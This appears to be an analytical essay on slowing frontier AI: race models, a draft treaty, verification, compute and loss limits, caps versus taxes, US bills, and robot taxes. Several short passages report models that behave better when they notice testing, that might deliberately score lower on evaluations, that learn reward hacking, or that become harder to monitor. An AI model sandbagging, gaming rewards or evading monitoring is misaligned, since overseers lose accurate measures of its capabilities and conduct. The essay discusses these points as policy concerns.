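*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a claim critics of a moratorium often make, that every country would gain by breaking it even if all would be safer keeping it, holds only for some payoffs. In the paper's model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, in which case both states lose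 C. There is no such risk if the winner paused.

Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything (W = 1). With the paper's main settings, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time instead of 50. Its payoffs are then as follows:

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
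| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics have in mind. When C is 5, each state does best by copying the other. A mutual pause is stable, but a state that expects its rival to race will race too, so the outcome depends on trust. When C is 10, a state does better to pause even if its rival races, because racing too would raise the risk of catastrophe from 12 to 15 percent.

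The exact conditions use s, the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and q, the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B measures how much speed a state gains by racing. A mutual pause is stable if, for each state,

$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,q-1$$

and stopping alone is in a state's interest if

$$C\ge\frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,q-1$$

The next table shows how high C must be for evenly matched states when one setting changes at a time.

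| Setting | Mutual pause is stable | Stopping alone pays |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage halved | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Outcome of the race twice as unpredictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk and is faster | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk but is no faster | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. Doubling the chance of losing control makes a state more willing to join a mutual pause but much less willing to stop alone. In the model, states gain speed by giving up safety (B equals 1 − s divided by the unpredictability of the race), so riskier racing is also faster, and a state that stops alone then has only a 5 percent chance of winning.

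Whether each rival stops also depends on their relative strength. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it should stop once C exceeds 1.4, whatever the laggard does. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking a leader that has stopped. Above 3.6 both stop, and they need less trust than equal rivals do, because the leader would stop anyway.

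Nobody has measured C, the cost relative to the prize. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. But a government that comes to believe in superintelligence may raise its estimates of both the cost and the prize, so C might not rise. The model also assumes that a mutual pause ends with somebody building superintelligence safely. If safety research made little progress during the pause, pausing would be worth less than 0.50.

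### How the number of rivals and their knowledge affect safety

An older model is bleaker. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Success is worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and another team's success 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0 to 1. At maximum enmity, losing is therefore as bad as a disaster. This corresponds to C = 0 in the newer model when W is 1, so it is not surprising that teams keep racing.

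Capability is random, and its range sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If that range is twice the range of safety levels, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

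More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win anyway and so risks less by cutting corners. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Knowledge of capabilities also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. In this example, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions.

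Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust, but note that secrecy about capability can make trust harder to build. Inspectors could partly avoid this conflict between secrecy and trust by confirming that a country has stopped without publishing how far it had got.

### Where restricted activity goes

Economists use the word leakage for the share of restricted activity that moves elsewhere. Suppose a US rule removes 10 units of AI development at home and 3 of them reappear abroad. Leakage is 30 percent, and world development falls by 7 units. If Chinese companies also do 2 units less because they have less American work to copy, leakage falls to 10 percent. If they did more than 3 units less, leakage would be negative.

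Relocation is the most familiar response. A company can move its training runs to another country, or rent computers there without moving its staff. The US government already faces the rental problem with its export controls on advanced chips. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, issued a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around them. A cap on American development would also need to cover data centres abroad, or companies could formally comply while training their models in other countries.

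In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defines distillation as using the outputs of a more advanced "teacher" model to improve a less advanced "student". Mahmood told a House committee that OpenAI had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and that developers who distil typically open fraudulent accounts and send the teacher model huge numbers of queries. Slowing the release of new models gives rivals less to distil, but they keep the outputs they have already collected.

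Rivals can steal model weights, training methods or chips. Lohn (2026) points out that China has an extra reason to steal Anthropic's Mythos because outsiders cannot try it. A government that restricts deployment but lets development continue may therefore reduce distillation but increase the incentive to steal. Halting development avoids this added incentive because companies would have no newer model to protect.

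Open releases undermine limits on use. If American companies cannot sell a capable model, their customers may download a foreign one, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

### Whether slowing American companies slows Chinese ones

Lifland and colleagues argue that pacing in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. *America First*, an essay written after the employees' letter of July 2026, points out that people who make the usual objection, that China would overtake if America slowed, often also say that China copies American models. These claims are in tension because a company that depends on copying can catch up with the leader but needs its own ideas to go further.

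Anthropic also believes this dependence exists but uses it to argue for tighter controls. It thinks Chinese companies have stayed close behind by using distillation and evading export controls, and that stopping both could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Others doubt that copying explains so much. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. It adds that most or all companies distil models, including those of their American competitors. Paper counts are weak evidence of who can build a frontier model, but *America First* itself accepts that Chinese companies invented techniques that American ones now use. *America First* also describes its own argument as speculation and calls for measuring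 what share of each foreign model's capability comes from American models, which nobody has yet done.

That share matters more for a long halt than for a short one. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and keep up their present speed as long as they have better American models to copy. If the United States stops for a year, they catch up after six months. They end the year three months ahead if they can then continue at only half speed, or six months ahead if they never needed American models. If the United States instead halves its speed, they catch up only at the end of the year.

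So even if Chinese companies copy a great deal, a unilateral halt can hand them the lead. Supporters of a worldwide ban agree. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US-only pause. That is a good reason to keep a unilateral pause short or to pace development instead, but a weaker reason to reject every slowdown, especially if better security and export controls lengthen the lead first.

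Another reply is that the countries may be pursuing different goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind and getting ahead by putting them into robots, drones and weapons. If that is right, a modest delay in developing frontier models matters less than how well each country uses the models it has. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, so at least one large Chinese company is interested in building it too.

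### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence built with today's methods likely to kill everyone. Their November 2025 draft international agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades, while people continued to use existing AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

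The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring above 10²², and caps further training of existing models at 10²³. These limits are strict enough to have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed, 16 such chips would need two years to reach the ban's threshold.

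Limits on computing power would soon become ineffective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so nobody would have to report the training run. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI and permits only approved methods in monitored training runs.

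Governments would verify compliance by registering existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory and inspecting how their owners use them. They would check the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Members would impose export controls and sanctions on countries that broke the rules or refused to join, and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project.

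The draft concedes that it would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. It also acknowledges that its numbers are guesses, that a covert project might still succeed and that there is no political will to adopt it. But it argues that a race to superintelligence would be worse on every count that matters, including the concentration of power. It proposes stopping before AI can automate AI research, because later rules would have to control the use of existing models as well as training. This is almost the opposite of Bostrom's advice to pause late, and it assumes that nobody can tell in time when a model has become dangerous.

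Because full agreement is out of reach, the draft proposes starting with transparency and confidence building. The United States and China have begun something similar. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports plans for a dialogue in which they would share testing methods and create a direct channel for serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the same occasion that American companies must keep their lead, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global regulation. The think tank IFP recommends using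 the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

### Whether anyone could catch a cheat

Verification is easiest for chips that governments already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors can monitor declared sites, since they can shut down any site they cannot check. They also expect that governments can track new chips, because TSMC makes almost all advanced ones and only three companies make the memory they need. Chips that are already hidden are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI located sites containing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect sites with around 10,000 H100s or more and may miss smaller ones.

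The draft's limit is 16, so a hidden site just too small for satellites to find reliably could exceed it about 600 times over. At full speed, such a site would complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day. Informants, sales records and electricity use may expose some of these sites, but smaller ones leave fewer traces. If governments track all new chips, though, cheaters cannot add to their hidden stock.

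A research ban is even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, too little for any known method to detect reliably. The paper lists 28 possible measures, including resident auditors and AI systems that review companies' code. It also gives reasons for some optimism. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers eventually need larger and more visible computers, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. But he expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and copies of an AI system are far harder to find than human experts.

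How good verification has to be depends on why countries would cheat. In the game with C = 1, breaking a mutual pause raises a state's payoff from 0.50 to 0.57. If its rival noticed early enough to resume racing on equal terms, the cheating state would get 0.28, so a 25 percent chance of being caught would deter it. With C = 5, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, and inspections are mainly useful for creating that trust. These figures apply to two governments that understand the danger the same way. A third country or a private group that thought the risk was negligible would be much harder to deter, and a single success could cause the catastrophe.

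## How a limit on the pace of AI would be set, enforced and lifted

Inspectors can enforce a limit only on something they can measure, and nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is. Every proposal for pacing AI therefore limits a proxy for danger, and companies can usually make some progress that the proxy does not measure.

### Computing power

Existing laws classify models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. This measure is practical because a company knows the number before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run.

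A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations no longer picks out the most capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding the threshold in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. A law that relied on this threshold alone would miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

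Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a threshold ten times lower would make up for about two years of progress, after which legislators would have to lower it again.

Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for producing training data. This is a reason to limit how a company uses all its computers instead of limiting single training runs. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety work, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety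 share, so they would have little reason to use it for valuable capability research. Auditors would therefore not have to judge what counts as safety work.

A limit set at a fixed percentage of a company's computing power becomes looser as the company buys more chips. Once that power has grown twentyfold, 5 percent of it equals everything the company has today. Lifland and colleagues would therefore adjust the percentages according to how fast capabilities are rising, so someone would still have to measure capabilities.

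### Pretraining loss

Companies train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well, such as solving problems or writing code that works. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

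In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed basing shared safety standards on this measure. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss.) In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki asks developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. The measure is appealing because it might give a warning before any test detects a dangerous ability.

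A limit in that range would take effect soon. An unreleased OpenAI model reached a loss of 0.732 in November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. At the earlier rate, 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half.

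Kaplan replied in December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. He considers the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The loss does not measure any gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

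| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

To estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same holds for closed models, progress under a limit on loss would continue at about half its former speed (range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably move money and researchers into reinforcement learning,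 and progress might then be faster than half speed. He also points out that half speed could be the right amount of slowing.

Kaplan also objects that companies could make the loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, they could change the last steps of pretraining and recover the lost ability during reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, so they don't care about it. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

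Outsiders can't compare different companies' losses, even when the companies are honest. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total error of 60. If one cuts the text into 60 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing the total error by the number of letters instead would solve this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. A harder problem is that each company tests its models on its own private text. A shared text would work only as long as nobody trained on it.

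The last drawback Kaplan raises is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would use smaller pretrained models and train them harder with rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in the rewards for one of them can teach a model to earn points by improper means. Kaplan's evidence comes from automated tests of misbehaviour on four recent Claude models. Lower scores are better, and 机器之心 reports that they fall from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

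This evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledges. The largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being watched. Comparing four model sizes also doesn't show what happens when a company gives the same model more reinforcement learning. OpenAI has found, too, that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but thinks better monitoring models can compensate.

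### Test scores

Kaplan would rather measure what a model can do after training. A single test soon stops being useful because models approach the highest score they can get. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Because some of the questions contain errors, the highest score a model can honestly get is about 93 percent. An index can avoid this ceiling by adding harder tests.

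Test scores are also harder to manipulate downwards than the loss, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. But scores depend on who runs the tests and how. In Anthropic's comparison of its models with OpenAI's, its models ran in their best internal set-up, while OpenAI's ran in their public one. A regulator would have to test unreleased models itself and allow for the possibility that some recognise a test and deliberately score lower.

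An index is also an average, so a model with an unremarkable score could still be exceptionally good at breaking into computers. And nobody knows the score at which AI becomes dangerous, so choosing a limit would be partly guesswork, as it would be for computation and loss.

Under Kaplan's own proposal, developers would keep using the loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. External evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Several measures are harder to game than one, but somebody must then decide what to do when they conflict, as the loss and the index do for GPT-4.5.

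### How soon a model may help to build the next one

Another approach is to restrict the use of AI in AI research, since Amodei and others fear that models will improve their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic announced in November that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months.

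Suppose that developing each generation of models takes six months, or two months once AI does most of the work, and that capability research stops completely during the wait. Progress would then fall to these shares of its former speed:

| Wait | Six-month generations | Two-month generations | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 81% | 26 |
| 60 days | 75% | 50% | 6 |
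| 90 days | 67% | 40% | 4 |
| 9 months | 40% | 18% | 1.3 |

A fixed wait slows progress most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when most advocates of pacing want a limit to work. In practice the slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because researchers could keep working with older models. A wait also doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last.

Enforcement would be difficult. Auditors would need to tell which conversations with a model count as capability research, even though much safety research uses the same methods. Companies could also upgrade a model continuously, so that no version ever counted as a new one. But an auditor with access to a company's systems could at least see who was using which model, which is simpler than predicting what the model might do.

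Of the limits discussed here, a minimum time between public releases would be the easiest to check but would achieve the least. Anthropic's staff already use its strongest unreleased model, which scored 186.3 on the company's internal index in November, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. Delaying the unreleased model's release protects the public from misuse, but doesn't reduce the risk that the model undermines the research it is helping with.

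### A cap, a tax or liability

A government also has to decide whether to cap the pace, tax it, or let companies choose the pace and make them pay for any harm. The economist Martin Weitzman compared caps and taxes in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result from either. But regulators rarely know what slowing down would cost a company, so they can set the pace with a cap without knowing the cost, or set the price of extra speed with a tax without knowing what pace companies will choose.

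Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2\,(c-b)}{2c^2}$$

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the value of extra speed. The value of each extra unit of speed falls at rate c as the pace increases, and the harm from each extra unit rises at rate b. If b is larger than c, the formula is negative and a cap is better.

In an invented example, companies receive all the gains from speed and bear none of the harm. The value of a further unit of speed starts at either 20 or 28, with equal probability, and falls by 1 with each unit. Only the companies know which starting value is right. If harm rises steeply, so that a further unit does harm equal to three times the current speed, the best cap is 6 units and the best tax is 18 per unit. If every unit instead does harm of 18, the best cap and the best tax are the same as before.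 However, the cap does better than the tax in the first case and worse in the second.

| Policy | Average net gain if harm rises steeply | Average net gain if harm is steady |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 6 | 72 | 18 |
| Tax of 18 per unit | 56 | 26 |
| Companies pay for all harm | 74 | 26 |
| Companies pay for a third of the harm | 0 | −46 |

Under the tax, companies choose a pace of 2 if speed is worth less than expected and 10 if it is worth more. This flexibility is useful when each increase in pace adds about the same harm. If the added harm grows steeply as the pace rises, a pace of 10 does too much damage, and the certainty of the cap is worth more than the flexibility of the tax.

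Full liability does best because companies then take the harm into account and know what speed is worth to them. It fails once the harm exceeds what they can pay. If they pay for only a third of the harm, they go so fast that society on average gains nothing in the steep case and loses in the steady one. Liability also fails in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that developers should stay liable for harm they cause by carelessness, but that liability can't replace regulation.

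Whether a tax or a cap suits AI better depends on the danger. The harm from AI-enabled fraud probably grows roughly in line with use, so a tax would suit it. A cap is better suited to the risk of losing control of a self-improving system, because a slightly faster pace might make oversight fail. A cap becomes even more attractive if AI is most profitable when it is most dangerous, since developers under a tax would then move fastest when the danger is greatest.

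However, Weitzman's argument depends on the cap limiting the activity that does the harm. A cap on pretraining loss controls only that loss, so if half of all progress continues through reinforcement learning, the regulator loses much of the certainty that made a cap better than a tax.

### From an open letter to bills

The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 wanted the government to help develop tools for pacing AI, but did not say how tight a limit should be. A week later, Lifland and colleagues offered four options. They would begin with a halt as a stopgap, then move to shares of computing power or an age limit on the models that companies use for research. In the long term, they prefer a ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company.

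They give 1 percent existential risk a month as an example of such a ceiling. Over five years, that adds up to 45 percent, so a ceiling this high could be acceptable only for a short time. One clear advantage of this policy over the others is that a company could advance faster by making its systems safer, whereas a cap on computation treats careful and careless companies alike. But assessors would have to put a number on a risk that experts disagree about by factors of ten or more, and Lifland and colleagues warn that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse that discretion.

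In September Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with China. According to Parekh, the heads of several competing companies agreed within hours, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was less ambitious in Washington. A draft bill it had been circulating leaked in October, and Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than before.

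On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Amodei (2026) asked for stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed auditors could block either step. Besides the waiting period for AI research, he wants capability thresholds that no model may cross without matching improvements in safety and security. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as some bank supervisors do inside banks.

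Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also took its own steps, postponing pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January and starting to move more than 100 technical staff to safety, security and related work. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, but one morning's price is little evidence of what a binding limit would cost.

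*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a limit on pace because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

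None of the three would override stronger state laws. In July, by contrast, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act has a weakness in its timing, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. On its recent trend, OpenAI's loss would pass Pachocki's proposed range more than a year before those measures started. For the near future, pacing therefore depends mainly on what companies do voluntarily and on the powers the government already has.

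### The critics

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Whether a limit would protect the leaders depends on its form. A fixed ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first and let others catch up, whereas a limit on how much each company could improve per year would preserve the current order, and the leader could keep its customers without having to improve faster than its rivals.

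Audits and evaluators also cost money, which is a heavier burden for a newcomer than for an established company. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier. This would spare most small companies, but a challenger would have to pay for audits and evaluators just as it was about to compete with the leaders. If the companies instead agreed among themselves to slow down, they could end up acting as a cartel. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Having a public regulator set the limit would answer Karpf's question about who decides, but would not reduce the costs for newcomers.

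Another complaint is that "pacing" has no settled meaning. Lifland and colleagues include a complete halt, while Leicht does not, so a politician who supports pacing could mean anything from a 14-day wait to several years without new models. The complaint is fair, and the solution is to specify a measure and a number, as Pachocki did, which allowed critics to make precise objections to his proposal.

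Others think the proposals are far too weak. Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that a company racing to superintelligence encourages others to race, even if it sets a good example on safety. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause, as Lifland did in December. This criticism is partly right, since Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a twentieth of what Lifland and colleagues suggested and slows progress by only 7 percent in the example above. The wait gives evaluators time to run some tests, but it would hardly give alignment research time to catch up. Amodei describes it as an experiment that may get longer.

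### When a limit should end

Pachocki would lift the first limit once developers reach a concrete milestone. The milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. A condition like this ties the length of the limit to its purpose. But if nobody meets the condition, a temporary limit becomes a permanent ban, and if the wording is vague, companies will claim to have met it. Amodei's condition, that safety must improve along with capability, is harder to apply because there is no common unit for measuring safety.

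An end date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not the research has succeeded. Anthropic combined an end date with a test of progress for its own delay, which lasts until January, or longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then. This is reasonable for a voluntary step, but a company that judges its own progress has an incentive to declare itself satisfied. A law could set an end date and let the regulator extend the limit only if it publishes evidence that the danger remains. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a similar rule, an adaptive speed limit whose cap rises only when the evidence supports it.

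Whether a limit should expire or be extended by default depends on how bad each mistake would be. Lifting it too early could do permanent harm, while one unnecessary six-month extension delays the benefits of AI by six months. That favours extending the limit when in doubt. But ten such extensions would add up to five years, and people who died in that time of diseases AI could have cured would also have suffered a permanent loss.

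Temporary restrictions on AI sometimes end. Nolan reported that a suspension of two Anthropic models in mid-2026 lasted several weeks, but it covered only those models and one company with a strong interest in getting them back. A general limit could be harder to lift because it would create groups that benefit from keeping it, such as auditors with paying clients and leading companies that face less competition. Officials would also get more blame for a disaster they had allowed than for a cure they had delayed.

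A limit can also come to cover more developers without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the law forbids models above a certain capability, and in the first year only five companies can afford to build one. If the cost falls by two thirds each year, the same model costs less than a hundredth as much after five years. A rule written for a few giant companies would then apply to universities and small firms, and enforcing it would require much closer surveillance than anyone had voted for.

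## Slowing automation to reduce losses to workers

So far, the case for slowing AI has rested on dangers such as extinction, cyberattacks or undiscovered harms. Even AI without these dangers could take away jobs faster than people can find new ones. Several economists have calculated whether a temporary slowdown would help, and most arrive at a tax of a few percent, which would slow automation without stopping it.

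### If the winners compensated the losers

In the simplest benchmark, society adopts any technology that raises total income, and the winners compensate the losers. Suppose an AI translation system cuts the income of 1,000 translators from $60,000 to $40,000 a year. They lose $20 million in total, while their customers and the system's owners gain $50 million. The winners could pay the translators $20 million and still be $30 million better off, so society has no reason to delay the system.

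Governments struggle to compensate only the workers who lose income to AI, because tax offices know what people earn but not what they would have earned without it. They can't easily pay translators whose income has fallen to $40,000 without also paying everyone else who earns that much. Translators who need two years to retrain can rarely borrow against the salary they expect afterwards. Few own shares in the company that makes the AI system, so the company's profits don't make up for their lost pay.

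### A tax that ends when today's workers retire

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) study a government that can tax income but not occupations. Their model has routine and non-routine workers. "Robots" are anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, which can include software. If the government could set a separate tax for each type of worker, it would compensate routine workers directly and leave robots untaxed.

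When payments depend on income, generous support for people with low incomes also tempts better-paid workers to work less. Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and makes $40,000 in 2,000 hours. A non-routine worker on $28 an hour could earn the same $40,000 in about 1,430 hours, collect the same payment and have more free time. A tax on robots narrows the gap between the two wages, which makes working less to qualify for the payment less tempting and lets the government be more generous to routine workers. But the economy produces less because businesses use fewer robots.

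The tax is temporary because people in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. Older routine workers made their choice before robots became cheap, so helping them doesn't affect anybody's training. Young people can still choose, and the planner wants them to train for non-routine work. Once the older workers have retired, the best robot tax is zero.

Rebelo and colleagues fitted the model to US wages and occupations from 1987 to 2017. They then calculated the best tax twice, first assuming that robots continued to get cheaper at the same pace, and then assuming that they got cheaper as fast as computers did between 1995 and 2015.

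| Decade starting | Robot tax, past pace | Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage | Robot tax, computer pace | Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.1% | 1.4 | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 1.5 | 0.2% | 2.8 |
| 2038 | 0.6% | 1.6 | 0% | 5.1 |

For comparison, they estimate that the US tax system already taxed robots at the equivalent of 1.8 percent after its 2017 reform.

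Faster progress makes the robot tax end sooner, even though it leaves routine workers much further behind. One reason is that robots become very cheap, so using fewer of them sacrifices a lot of output. The other is that it becomes efficient for routine workers to work fewer hours, so a higher hourly wage helps them less than a direct payment would.

The government also has to keep its promise to end the tax. In 2038 there will be new routine workers who can no longer retrain, and a sympathetic government would want to tax robots again. If young people expect this, fewer of them will learn non-routine skills.

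A more serious doubt is whether AI will leave any safe occupation to train for. In the model, robots never replace non-routine workers, and every worker eventually becomes non-routine. But AI systems that write software and do research compete with those workers. If AI took over most non-routine work, the retirement of routine workers would no longer solve the problem, and the argument for ending the tax after three decades would fail.

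### How large the tax should be

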